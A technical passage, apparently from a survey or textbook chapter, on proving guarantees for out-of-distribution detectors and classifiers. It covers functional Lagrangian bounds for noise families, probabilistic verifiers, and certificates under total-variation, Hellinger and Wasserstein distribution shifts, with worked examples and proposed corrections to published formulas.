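A later paper by the same group applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error in a simulated environment. In Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, an outlier is a change from one state to the next that would be improbable in the training environment, for example because gravity is different. Five networks each reconstruct the new state, and the detector compares their errors with errors recorded during training. The paper claims a guaranteed detection rate of $1-\delta$.

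The threshold again comes entirely from the training environment. The detector raises an alarm unless at least one of the five networks' errors is among the lowest share $\delta$ of its recorded errors. At $\delta=0.05$, this happens for each network on about 5% of normal transitions, so at most 25% of normal transitions can pass and at least 75% set off the alarm. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high rate of false alarms. A similar alarm rate would carry over to outliers only if they were at least as hard to reconstruct as normal transitions, which the calibration can't establish. In tests with altered physics, disturbed actions and rarely visited states, the detector's overall AUC ranged from 75.9% to 87.5% across four environments. This was better than the earlier methods in the comparison, but it doesn't guarantee detection.

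Other recent papers claim only what in-distribution data can support. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) bounds the false alarm rate of a monitor that watches a robot, and explains that guaranteeing the detection of failures would require assumptions about the outliers or examples of failures. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) takes the same position on a detector built around a generative model. In-distribution data are enough to limit the share of inliers the detector rejects, but balancing that share against missed outliers requires examples of outliers. If the generative model is poor, the detector should miss more outliers, but the limit on rejected inliers still holds.

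Even that limit assumes that the in-distribution stays the same after calibration. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, detectors calibrated on training data rejected 1.94 times as many in-distribution inputs as intended because the test data had drifted, which would mean 9.7% for a target of 5%. The paper also proves that unlabelled inputs cannot always reveal the cause. It constructs two cases that give the detector exactly the same distribution of inputs, one in which the in-distribution has drifted harmlessly and one in which outliers have mixed with it.

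## Proving a bound for families of noise distributions

A noise family, such as all zero-mean errors within fixed limits, contains infinitely many distributions, so nobody can test them one at a time. Berrada and colleagues use a method they call the functional Lagrangian to bound a classifier's average output for all of them at once.

Part of the idea appeared earlier in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, where Dvijotham, Garnelo and Fawzi (2018) argued that worst-case guarantees for models that make random choices are likely to be too loose or even vacuous. They proposed requiring instead that the output satisfy a constraint with high probability, whatever input the model receives. The functional Lagrangian covers both random choices inside the network and uncertainty about the input distribution.

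### Lagrange multipliers in a small network

The small network used earlier to illustrate interval bounds computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

from two inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. Interval bounds limit the output to 0.4, but its true maximum is 0.2. If $a$ and $b$ stand for the two quantities inside the ReLU functions, interval bounds let each vary freely between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. They ignore the fact that $a=x_1-x_2$ and $b=x_1+x_2-1$ depend on the same two inputs.

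Lagrange multipliers take these equations partly into account. A multiplier is a number $\theta$ by which we multiply the error in an equation before adding it to the quantity we want to maximise:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b)+\theta(x_1-x_2-a)+\theta(x_1+x_2-1-b).$$

Whenever the equations hold, the added terms are zero. We can therefore maximise over all values of $x_1$, $x_2$, $a$ and $b$, including those that violate the equations, and the result cannot be lower than the true maximum. The maximisation also splits into separate parts:

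$$\max_a\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\theta a\big)+\max_b\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(b)-\theta b\big)+\max_x\theta(2x_1-1).$$

This is the interval bound of 0.4 when $\theta=0$. Setting $\theta=\tfrac12$ makes each part equal to 0.1 and lowers the bound to 0.3. No other values give a smaller bound, even with a different multiplier for each equation.

Berrada and colleagues get closer by replacing the number with a function. We subtract any function $\lambda(a,b)$ and add it back with $a$ and $b$ written in terms of the inputs:

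$$\max_{a,b}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b)-\lambda(a,b)\big)+\max_x\lambda(x_1-x_2,\;x_1+x_2-1).$$

This is an upper bound for the same reason as before, and $\lambda(a,b)=\theta(a+b)$ gives back the ordinary multipliers.

Now suppose each input is 0.5 plus a random error that averages zero and never exceeds 0.1 in either direction. To bound the average output, we replace the last maximum with the largest average of $\lambda$ under any allowed noise. For a linear $\lambda$, that average is zero because each error averages zero. The table compares four multipliers. The quadratic one is $0.5(a+b)+1.77(a^2+b^2)$.

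| Multiplier | Bound for every input within ±0.1 | Bound for the average under every zero-mean noise within ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Linear | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Quadratic | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| The network's own output function | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last row contains the true values. If the errors are $d_1$ and $d_2$, the output equals $d_1+\max(|d_1|,|d_2|)$. It reaches 0.2 at $d_1=0.1$, but its average under zero-mean noise is at most 0.1, since the $d_1$ term averages to zero.

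### Multipliers between the layers

In a network with many layers, and possibly with random weights, the constraints link whole distributions. Let $p_k$ be the distribution of values after layer $k$, with $p_0$ the distribution of the input, and let $\pi_k(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the next layer turns $x$ into $y$. Then

$$p_{k+1}(y)=\int\pi_k(y\mid x)\,p_k(x)\,dx\quad\text{for every possible }y.$$

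This is a separate equation for every $y$, so each $y$ needs its own multiplier. The collection of these multipliers is a function, $\lambda_{k+1}(y)$. After adding the equations to the objective and grouping the terms by layer, as in the small network, Berrada and colleagues obtain

$$g(\lambda)=\underbrace{\max_{p_0\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E_{x\sim p_0}\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_0(x)}[\lambda_1(y)]}_{\text{input term}}+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\underbrace{\max_{x\in\mathcal X_k}\Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_k(x)}[\lambda_{k+1}(y)]-\lambda_k(x)\Big)}_{\text{hidden-layer terms}}+\underbrace{\max_{x\in\mathcal X_K}\big(c(x)-\lambda_K(x)\big)}_{\text{output term}}.$$

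Here $c(x)$ is the quantity whose average we want to bound, such as the probability of one class, and $\mathcal X_k$ is a box that contains every possible value after layer $k$. Only the input term involves the distribution family. In the hidden layers, the best distribution puts all its probability on one point, so we only need to search over points.

Their Theorem 1 states that $g(\lambda)$ is an upper bound for any choice of functions $\lambda_k$. When the worst distribution in the family is passed through the network, each maximum in $g(\lambda)$ is at least as large as the average of its term under the resulting distribution at that layer, so $g(\lambda)$ is at least the sum of these averages. Every $\lambda_k$ appears in that sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the $\lambda_k$ terms cancel and leave the true average of $c$.

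The theorem also identifies multipliers that make the bound exact. The last is $\lambda_K=c$, and each earlier $\lambda_k(x)$ is the average of $\lambda_{k+1}$ over the next layer's outputs, so $\lambda_k(x)$ is the average final result for a network that starts at layer $k$ with the value $x$. The hidden-layer and output terms then vanish, but the input term becomes the original problem, which is no easier to solve. Useful multipliers have to be simple enough that each maximum is easy to compute.

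Berrada and colleagues choose a simple type of function for the multipliers and adjust its parameters by gradient descent to lower the bound. They can solve the maximisations approximately during this search because the theorem holds for any multipliers. In the final evaluation, each maximum has to be exact or too high, since an underestimate could put the result below the true value.

The output term is the difficult one to maximize because the softmax function has many local peaks once we subtract $\lambda_K$. Berrada and colleagues solve it exactly for linear multipliers by checking every combination of logits at their lower limits, at their upper limits or in between. Ten classes give $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations, which a cluster of processors can check in milliseconds, but a hundred classes would give about $5\times10^{47}$. The published equation for the candidate peaks also needs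 a correction, because it contains $m_i(1-r)$ where the preceding steps give $m_i-r$. Here $m_i$ is 1 for the class in question and 0 for the others, and $r$ is the class's share of the probability among the logits held at a limit. A program that misses a peak could report an upper bound that is too low.

An earlier version of the paper, *Verifying Probabilistic Specifications with Functional Lagrangians* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021), gives a way to avoid the exponential computation. It divides the range of the class probability into slices and solves a convex problem for each one, which computers can do efficiently. The resulting bound exceeds the exact maximum by at most the width of one slice. With slices of 0.01, the bound for a classifier with a hundred classes would be at most one percentage point too high.

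### How much richer multipliers gain

The same earlier version compares several types of multiplier on an ordinary point-wise problem. The task is to certify that a network still classifies MNIST handwritten digits correctly when every pixel can change by up to 0.1. The table shows averages over the first 100 test images.

| Multiplier | Run time in seconds | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25,000 | 72% |
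| Small neural network, 5 hidden units | 43,100 | 76% |
| Small neural network, 20 hidden units | 123,000 | 77% |
| Quadratic | 43,000 | 79% |
| Specialised method for point-wise problems | about 1,000 | 88% |

More flexible functions give better bounds, but part of the improvement is automatic because Berrada and colleagues also counted, for each type, the best bound from simpler types. The specialised method, which uses semidefinite programming (optimisation over matrices), certified more images in a small fraction of the time. The case for functional multipliers therefore rests on problems that this kind of method cannot express, such as families of noise distributions.

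### A correction to the published example

The final version of the paper illustrates the theorem with one random step. The input $X_0$ comes from any distribution on $[-1,1]$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and the next value $X_1$ comes from a normal distribution with parameters $X_0^2$ and 1, truncated to $[0,1]$. The goal is to bound the average of $e^{-X_1}$ from above. The range of $X_1$ alone gives a bound of 1, and Berrada and colleagues report that a linear multiplier lowers it to about 0.37.

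This figure is too low to be a valid bound. As the earlier discussion of specifications noted, the family contains only one distribution, an even coin flip between $-1$ and $1$. In both cases $X_0^2=1$, so $X_1$ always has the same distribution, and its average can be calculated directly:

$$\mathbb E[X_1]=1+\frac{\varphi(-1)-\varphi(0)}{\Phi(0)-\Phi(-1)}\approx1-\frac{0.157}{0.341}\approx0.540,$$

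where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. The average of $e^{-X_1}$ works out at exactly $e^{-1/2}$, or about 0.607.

The error comes from using $X_0^2$ as the mean of $X_1$. This is the mean before the cut-off, which lowers the mean by removing everything above 1. Since $X_1$ lies in $[0,1]$, its mean can be 1 only if it always equals 1.

With the correct mean, the best linear multiplier is $\lambda(x)=-0.632x$. The output term is then 1, so the bound is $1-0.632\times0.540\approx0.659$. A quadratic multiplier lowers it to about 0.609, and $\lambda(x)=e^{-x}$ gives the exact value of 0.607. The theorem is unaffected, and the example still shows that the method improves on the range-based bound of 1.

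### Exponential multipliers and independent pixels

For noise, a linear multiplier uses only the average error, and a quadratic one also uses the variances. Berrada and colleagues add an exponential function, whose average depends on the whole distribution. They apply it to the values $x$ that the first layer computes before its ReLU functions:

$$\lambda_1(x)=\alpha^\top x+\exp(\gamma^\top x+\kappa).$$

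The sub-Gaussian condition, which limits the average of $e^{t\omega}$ for each pixel's error $\omega$, was made for this kind of function. If the errors are independent, the average of a product of exponentials is the product of their averages, and each factor has a known limit. For an outlier $\mu$ and a first layer with weights $w$ and constants $b$, the input term is then at most

$$\alpha^\top(w\mu+b)+\exp\Big(\gamma^\top(w\mu+b)+\kappa+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|w^\top\gamma\|^2\Big).$$

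The paper prints this formula without $\gamma^\top w\mu$ in the exponent. With no noise, the exponential part must equal its value at the outlier, which requires the missing term. If the term is positive, the printed formula gives a bound that is too low. The omission may be only a misprint, and it does not affect the experimental results if the code includes the term.

A 28 by 28 pixel image shows how much independence matters. If all 784 pixels have weight 1 and each error is within ±0.04, the errors can add up to $784\times0.04=31.36$. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be $+0.04$ or $-0.04$, the standard deviation of their sum is only $0.04\times\sqrt{784}=1.12$, which is 28 times smaller.

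Suppose a simple detector wrongly accepts an outlier when its pixel errors add up to at least 5. The following table shows the upper bound that each multiplier gives on the probability of acceptance.

| Information about the noise | Multiplier | Bound on the probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of ±0.04 | Any | 100% |
| Limits and zero mean | Linear | 86% |
| Limits, zero mean and independence | Quadratic | 4.8% |
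| Independence and the sub-Gaussian condition with $\sigma=0.04$ | Exponential | 0.005% |
| Independence and the sub-Gaussian condition with $\sigma=0.1$ | Exponential | 20% |

The exponential multiplier is $\lambda(s)=e^{t(s-5)}$, where $s$ is the sum of the errors. It is at least 1 whenever the detector accepts the outlier, and its average is at most $e^{784\sigma^2t^2/2-5t}$. Minimizing this expression over $t$ gives the bounds in the table.

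None of the last three rows applies to a flickering lamp, which changes all pixels together. If the lamp is equally likely to raise or lower every pixel by 0.04, the sum is 31.36 half the time, and the detector then accepts the outlier. Each pixel's error, taken alone, is still within the limits, has zero mean and meets the sub-Gaussian condition. Berrada and colleagues also assume that all pixel errors follow the same distribution, but the derivation doesn't require that assumption.

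### The experiment with noise families

Berrada and colleagues tested the exponential multipliers on a small MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units. Training lowered the network's confidence on outliers, which the earlier version of the paper identifies as handwritten English letters, but did nothing to make the network easy to certify. The noise family allowed errors within $\varepsilon=0.04$, with $\sigma=0.1$.

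| Method | GAUC |
|---|---|
| Bound propagation from the limits on the noise | 5.4% |
| Linear multipliers | 5.6% |
| Linear and exponential multipliers | 23.2% |

In the earlier version, Berrada and colleagues report that the comparable point-wise method took just under six minutes per problem on average, and that noise families took about as long. At that speed, 1,000 letters would take about 100 hours, even with one problem per letter.

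Part of the large increase from 5.6% to 23.2% may not come from the exponential function. According to the earlier version, the method with linear multipliers uses only the limits on the errors, not their zero mean. In the small network above, adding the zero mean alone lowered the linear bound from 0.30 to 0.20. A fair test of the exponential part would also include linear multipliers that use the zero mean, but the paper doesn't report one.

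The choice of $\sigma=0.1$ probably made the result worse than necessary. Zero-mean errors within ±0.04 always meet the sub-Gaussian condition with $\sigma=0.04$, so raising $\sigma$ to 0.1 adds no distributions to the family but multiplies the noise part of the exponent by 6.25. With $\sigma=0.04$ and the same multipliers, no ceiling could rise, so the GAUC would stay the same or improve.

Even so, a GAUC of 23.2% is well below the 50% of a detector that gives every input the same score. The paper reports no AUC under attack for this experiment, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the detector rather than loose bounds. A related result suggests the bounds are loose. For the same type of network and outliers, the AUC was still 86% under an attack with changes of up to 0.03, and random noise normally does much less harm than an attack.

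The bound is loose partly because Berrada and colleagues compute the boxes $\mathcal X_k$ from the limits on the errors alone. The boxes therefore contain values that independent noise would almost never produce, and the hidden-layer terms have to cover those values too. The multipliers after the first layer are also linear, so the proof doesn't use the shape of the noise beyond that layer.

Another problem with the 23.2% is that its certificate limits the average probability of each class separately, which, as explained earlier, does not limit the confidence on individual noisy pictures. No choice of ceilings avoids this problem. The ten averages add up to 1, so the ten ceilings add up to at least 1, and a classifier could always pick digits at random with full confidence and still respect every ceiling. The guarantee would apply to a system that averages the class probabilities over many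 noisy pictures of the same scene before computing the confidence. The weaker figures of 5.4% and 5.6% hold for every single picture, because their ceilings cover every possible error within the limits.

The functional Lagrangian can also fix this problem if $c(x)$ is the largest of the ten class probabilities instead of the probability of one class. The output term is then the largest of the ten output terms that the existing algorithm computes, provided all classes share the same multipliers. This gives a bound on mean confidence, which limits the share of noisy pictures that the detector accepts. The bound would be at least as high as the separate class bounds, so the GAUC would probably fall below 23.2% with the same settings.

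The zero-mean condition also models cameras imperfectly. Pictures of handwritten letters consist largely of pure black pixels with a value of 0. A camera can't record anything darker, so an error of ±0.04 becomes either 0 or $+0.04$. The recorded error averages $+0.02$, which puts its distribution outside the family. Zero-mean noise on a black pixel must either produce negative values or leave the pixel unchanged.

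### Point-wise results and random weights

The other out-of-distribution experiments consider changes within a ball around each outlier, with no distribution over the changes, but some of the networks have random weights. A Bayesian network draws its weights from a probability distribution for each prediction, and a network with Monte Carlo dropout switches off randomly chosen units. Both average the class probabilities over many draws, so the appropriate bound is on the average probability of each class.

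Linear multipliers suit these networks because the average over a layer's random weights depends only on the mean weights. Ordinary bound propagation must allow for every weight taking its worst possible value at the same time. The table shows results, in percent, from the earlier version of the paper, with bound propagation as the baseline.

| Classifier and outliers | Radius | GAUC, baseline | GAUC, linear multipliers | AAUC |
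|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, letters | 0.01 | 65 | 79 | 91 |
| Digits, letters | 0.03 | 10 | 15 | 86 |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 65 | 86 | 95 |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1 | 8 | 81 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 1/255 | 30 | 40 | 75 |
| Digits with Bayesian weights, letters | 0.01 | 59 | 68 | 87 |
| Digits with Bayesian weights, letters | 0.03 | 46 | 54 | 89 |
| Digits with dropout, letters | 0.01 | 44 | 28 | 72 |
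| Digits with dropout, letters | 0.03 | 1.6 | 12 | 58 |

The linear multipliers improve the guarantee in every row except the one for the dropout network at a radius of 0.01, where bound propagation is better by 16 points. Both bounds are valid, so an engineer can compute both and keep the better one for each image. The three classifiers without dropout that have results at two radii gain more at the smaller radius, while the dropout network gains only at the larger one. At a radius of 0.03, the first two classifiers have a GAUC of at most 15%, although their AUCs under attack stay above 80%.

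The figures for the Bayesian network also show that one attack was weak. A larger ball contains every image in the smaller one, so the worst-case AUC can't rise with the radius. If both tests used the same images, the true value at 0.03 is at most 87%, and the attack that only lowered it to 89% didn't find the worst case.

In the final version, Berrada and colleagues certified a larger VGG-type network with dropout, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with CIFAR-100 images as outliers. The GAUC rose from 0% with the earlier method to 29.5%. This result is better known, but it is point-wise and cannot be meaningfully compared with the 23.2% for noise families on a small digit classifier. In the same paper, they also certified a Bayesian network's digit classifications, raising the share that provably survive small pixel changes from 60.2% to 74.6%.

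These proofs need boxes that contain all possible values after every layer, but normally distributed weights have no upper limit. For the Bayesian network in the earlier version, Berrada and colleagues therefore cut off each weight's distribution at three standard deviations. This removes only 0.27% of the probability for one weight, but a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and ten outputs has about 118,000 weights. On average, about 320 of them would fall outside the cut-off in a draw from the original distribution. The certificate therefore applies to the modified network. A similar proof for the original network could hold only with high probability and would need wider boxes.

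### Probabilistic verifiers since 2025

Much of the later work on probabilistic verification starts from a single known distribution. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe. It uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, divides the input space along that boundary with decision trees, and keeps refining the regions that matter most. *BaB-prob* (2025) uses branch and bound, splitting the problem into cases by the values that enter the activation functions. *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026) follows a probability density from the inputs through the layers.

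Such methods could also cover a family in which no member is much more likely than a reference distribution to produce any given set of inputs. If a verifier proves a miss rate of at most 0.01% for the reference, the rate is at most 0.2% for every distribution that makes each set of inputs at most 20 times as likely as the reference does. This is the argument used earlier for rotated house numbers, except that a proof replaces the random samples, which removes the risk that they were unrepresentative.

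For a detector, a bound on a probability is more useful than a bound on an average. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the cumulative distribution function of a network's output under random inputs. If the output is the confidence score, the lower bound at the threshold is a guaranteed minimum detection rate for that noise distribution. The bounds provably converge to the true function as the approximation becomes finer. The method so far requires inputs in a bounded box, and the paper leaves larger networks to future work.

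*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) addresses the problem of wide boxes by estimating the range of each layer's values from samples and using these tighter ranges in an ordinary point-wise proof. The method helped with competition problems that the best formal verifiers had left undecided. However, its bounds hold only at a stated confidence level and don't account for the noise distribution.

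*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) gives a method that covers the family of all distributions with a given mean and covariance matrix, which records how much each pixel varies and how pixels vary together. The method therefore doesn't require the pixels to be independent or the errors to be bounded. It also covers noise from a flickering lamp, as long as the covariance matrix includes the lamp's effect.

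The certified property is the worst-case conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). At a risk level of 20%, this is the average loss over the worst 20% of cases, under whichever distribution in the family makes that average highest. The proof resembles a functional Lagrangian with quadratic functions. Semidefinite programming finds a quadratic function of the input that is never less than the loss, and whose worst-case CVaR can be calculated from the mean and covariance alone.

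Bounds based only on the mean and covariance can be very cautious. For pictures with 64 pixels, the squared distance from the mean, scaled by the covariance, averages 64 for every member of the family. Over the farthest 20% of cases, the average is about 80 for a Gaussian distribution but 320 for the worst member, which puts 80% of its probability exactly on the mean. The mean and covariance also have to be right. They usually come from data, so Kishida advises choosing the risk level with the size of the dataset in mind.

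Kishida tested the method on a classifier of 8-by-8-pixel digit images. The family contained distributions with the same mean and covariance as the images of the digit 6, and samples were drawn from six of them. The classifier labeled all normal and uniform samples correctly. For Student's t-distribution, which produces more extreme values, the accuracy was 94.3%, and the average margin between 6 and the highest-scoring other digit was slightly negative ($-0.092$) over the worst 20% of samples. This does not necessarily contradict the certificate, because the stated requirement compares 6 with one other digit at a time, while the test uses the highest-scoring other digit in each sample. In the noise-family experiment, separate bounds for each class likewise differ from a bound on the highest class score.

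None of these later papers reports a certified AUC for outliers under a family of noise distributions. Adapting Kishida's method to that task would also require much larger calculations. The matrix in its main condition has one row for each input and hidden unit, plus one more. That makes 97 rows for the digit classifier, and it would make 10,757 for the small convolutional network in the noise-family experiment by Berrada and colleagues.

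## Certificates for all distributions near a sampled one

The proofs for noise families track probabilities through every layer of a network, which has limited them to fairly small classifiers. Another approach needs only the network's outputs. A tester measures the detector's performance on a sample of outliers, states how far the distribution of real outliers may be from the sampled one, and calculates how much the performance can drop within that distance. The calculation is often a single formula that works for a network of any size. The hard part is choosing how to measure the distance between distributions and how large a distance, called the radius, to allow.

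### Total variation

The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of inputs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

It ranges from 0 to 1. If $A$ is the set of inputs that the detector rejects, then $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$ are its detection rates on the two distributions, and they can differ by at most the distance. A detector that rejects 97% of the sampled distribution therefore still rejects at least

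$$0.97-0.05=0.92$$

of any distribution within a distance of 0.05.

This bound is exact if the detector accepts at least one input. Moving 5% of the probability from rejected inputs to an accepted one produces a distribution at distance 0.05 with a detection rate of 92%. The AUC also falls by at most the distance, because it is an average of numbers between 0 and 1. But if the AUC falls from 97% to 92%, it no longer guarantees any detection at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

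The starting value of 97% must hold for the whole sampled distribution. A tester should therefore use a lower confidence limit from independent draws, not the observed rate.

### The Hellinger distance

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance instead. For distributions with densities $p$ and $q$ it is

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\int\big(\sqrt{p(z)}-\sqrt{q(z)}\big)^2dz}.$$

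It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input.

For a detector's miss rate, the bound follows from a little geometry. The function $\sqrt p$ behaves like a vector of length 1, because its squares add up to 1. The angle $\beta$ between $\sqrt p$ and $\sqrt q$ satisfies $\cos\beta=1-H^2$. If the detector misses a share $\epsilon$ of $P$, then $\sqrt p$ makes an angle $\alpha$ with the space of functions that are zero on every accepted input, where $\sin^2\alpha=\epsilon$. Moving to a distribution within Hellinger distance $\rho$ can increase this angle by at most $\beta=\arccos(1-\rho^2)$. As long as the two angles add up to at most 90 degrees, the new miss rate is at most

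$$\sin^2(\alpha+\beta)=\epsilon+2(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}\sqrt{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2\epsilon).$$

The right-hand side is the formula that Weber and colleagues give for a classifier's error rate. With a miss rate of 3% and a radius of 0.1, the angles are 9.97 and 8.11 degrees, so the new miss rate is at most 9.6% and the certified detection rate is 90.4%. The guarantee weakens quickly as the radius grows:

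| Hellinger radius | Certified detection rate, starting from 97% |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 94.1% |
| 0.1 | 90.4% |
| 0.2 | 80.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.0% |
| 0.5 | 39.0% |

No better formula exists for this family. Raising the missed outliers from 3% to 9.6% of the total, without changing anything else, gives a distribution at a distance of exactly 0.1.

The general theorem covers any loss between 0 and a fixed maximum. For a maximum of 1, a mean loss $\mu$ and a variance $v$ on the sampled distribution, the mean loss on any distribution within the radius is at most

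$$\mu+2(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}\sqrt v+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)\Big(1-\mu-\frac{v}{1-\mu}\Big),$$

provided the radius is not too large. The variance matters because a change in the distribution can make high losses more common only if some losses are high. Suppose two detectors both give outliers an average score of 0.20, but the standard deviation of the scores is 0.1 for one and 0.4 for the other. At a radius of 0.1, the average can rise to 0.24 for the steadier detector and to 0.32 for the other.

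For the AUC, the loss on a pair of one outlier and one in-distribution input is 1 when the outlier scores higher. Weber and colleagues let both distributions shift by up to $\rho$, so the distribution of pairs shifts by at most $\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}$. At $\rho=0.1$, an AUC of 97% on the sampled distributions guarantees an AUC of at least 86.7% on the shifted ones. If only the outlier distribution shifts, the guarantee rises to 90.4%.

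### Results for large classifiers

The formula treats the model as a black box, so Weber and colleagues could apply it to EfficientNet-B7, a large classifier for the thousand classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. They describe the result as the first non-vacuous certificate of this kind at that scale. The paper plots guaranteed performance against the radius, at 99% confidence, but doesn't list the values. As a rough guide, if the error rate is 15% on the sampled distribution, the formula bounds it at 26.4% on any distribution within a radius of 0.1. For the AUC, they trained a separate network to distinguish two ImageNet classes, water ouzels (a type of bird) and stoves.

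Earlier certificates based on the Wasserstein distance required limits on how sharply a model's output or slope can change, and these limits are hard to compute for large networks. Weber and colleagues compared two of these methods with their own on artificial two-dimensional data. The older bounds became looser as the networks grew, while theirs hardly changed.

Their printed finite-sample formula needs a correction. At a radius of zero, it bounds the true mean loss by the sample mean with 99% confidence, but a sample mean is often below the true mean. The derivation should add a term of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ for losses between 0 and 1, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. For 10,000 draws at 99% confidence, this raises the bound by 1.6 percentage points.

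A tester can bound a detector's miss rate without this formula by putting a binomial upper limit directly into the sine formula. In the earlier example, 3,000 draws without a miss put the miss rate below 0.1% on the sampled distribution, so it is below 3.0% on every distribution within a radius of 0.1.

### The same change under two distances

Total variation and the Hellinger distance can give very different guarantees for the same change in the outliers. The table assumes a detector that rejects 99% of house numbers and 95% of letters, and so 97% of an equal mixture of the two. In one case, letters increase to 60% of the outliers. In the other, 5% of the outliers are of a kind that the sample could never have contained, and the other 95% are still an equal mixture of house numbers and letters.

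| | More letters | 5% of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.071 | 0.159 |
| Guarantee from total variation | 87% | 92% |
| Guarantee from Hellinger distance | 92.6% | 84.9% |
| Direct calculation | 96.6% | at least 92.1% |

The Hellinger distance gives the better guarantee when the proportions change, and total variation when a new kind appears. The direct calculation beats both because it uses what the tester knows about the change, whereas a guarantee based on either distance must hold for every change of the same size. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They generated 100,000 random changes in class proportions for image and text classifiers, some with previously unseen classes. The certificates held, but there was a clear gap between them and the measured errors.

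The gap was much smaller for a classifier of coloured digits that had learned to rely on colour. It made no mistakes with the training colours and failed when the colours were swapped. If a share $s$ of the digits has swapped colours, a classifier that fails on all of them has an error rate of $s$, which is exactly what the Hellinger formula gives for an initial error rate of zero. The same is true of a detector that misses every outlier of a new kind.

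### Randomising the input against Wasserstein shifts

Total variation and the Hellinger distance ignore how similar two different inputs are. Replacing a picture with a slightly redder version counts as much to them as replacing it with a picture of something else. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ takes similarity into account. It is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

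Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, bound a classifier's accuracy for every distribution within a given $W_1$ distance. They randomly transform each input before classifying it, and the certificate applies to the classifier with this step included. It rests on a function $\psi$ that limits how easily anyone could tell two inputs apart after randomisation. For inputs at distance $d$, the total variation distance between their randomised versions is at most $\psi(d)$. The proof has three steps:

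1. Pair each original input with the shifted input to which its probability moves. By the definition of $W_1$, the average distance within pairs is at most $\varepsilon$.
2. The classifier's chance of being right differs by at most $\psi(d)$ between the two members of a pair at distance $d$.
3. Average over the pairs. Since $\psi$ is concave (it flattens out as $d$ grows), the average of $\psi(d)$ is at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$.

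The accuracy therefore changes by at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$, whatever network does the classifying.

A colour shift in the paper multiplies the red, green and blue values of a picture by $2^{\theta_R}$, $2^{\theta_G}$ and $2^{\theta_B}$, and then rescales the picture so that its highest value is 1. The size of the shift is the length of the shortest vector $(\theta_R,\theta_G,\theta_B)$ that produces it. Doubling the red values therefore counts as a distance of at most 1. If the randomisation adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the three exponents, then

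$$\psi(\varepsilon)=2\Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. An average shift of 0.1 costs at most 5.0 percentage points with $\sigma=0.8$. With $\sigma=10$, even an average shift of 1 costs at most 4.0 points, but noise this strong destroys most of the colour information.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a simpler randomisation, which picks one of the three colour channels at random, scales its highest value to 1 and sets the other two to zero. A colour shift only multiplies each channel by a constant, and the scaling cancels that constant, so $\psi$ is zero. Their CIFAR-10 classifier has a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. With random hue rotation, the certified accuracy is 87.9% for any hue shift. Both guarantees come from discarding the information that the shift changes, and would be much less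 useful for a task that depends on colour.

### An average budget and a fixed budget

A limit on $W_1$ restricts the average change, so some inputs can change a great deal if others change little. Suppose a detector rejects every outlier in the sample, and it takes a change of size 0.5 to make it accept any one of them. If each outlier can change by at most 0.05, the detection rate stays at 100%. If only the average change is limited to 0.05, an attacker can change one outlier in ten by 0.5 and leave the rest alone, which lowers the detection rate to 90%.

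Point-wise certificates cover a Wasserstein-infinity ball, which applies the same fixed budget to every image. The $W_1$ ball of the same radius limits only the average change, so it contains the Wasserstein-infinity ball, and a certificate for it is stronger. The average limit also suits natural changes better, because fog, for example, may be absent on most days and thick on a few. Kumar and colleagues tested an average budget with an attack that leaves unchanged the images that would need the largest changes to be misclassified. An undefended classifier's accuracy under this attack was far below the accuracy they could certify for their own classifier.

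### From classifiers to outlier detectors

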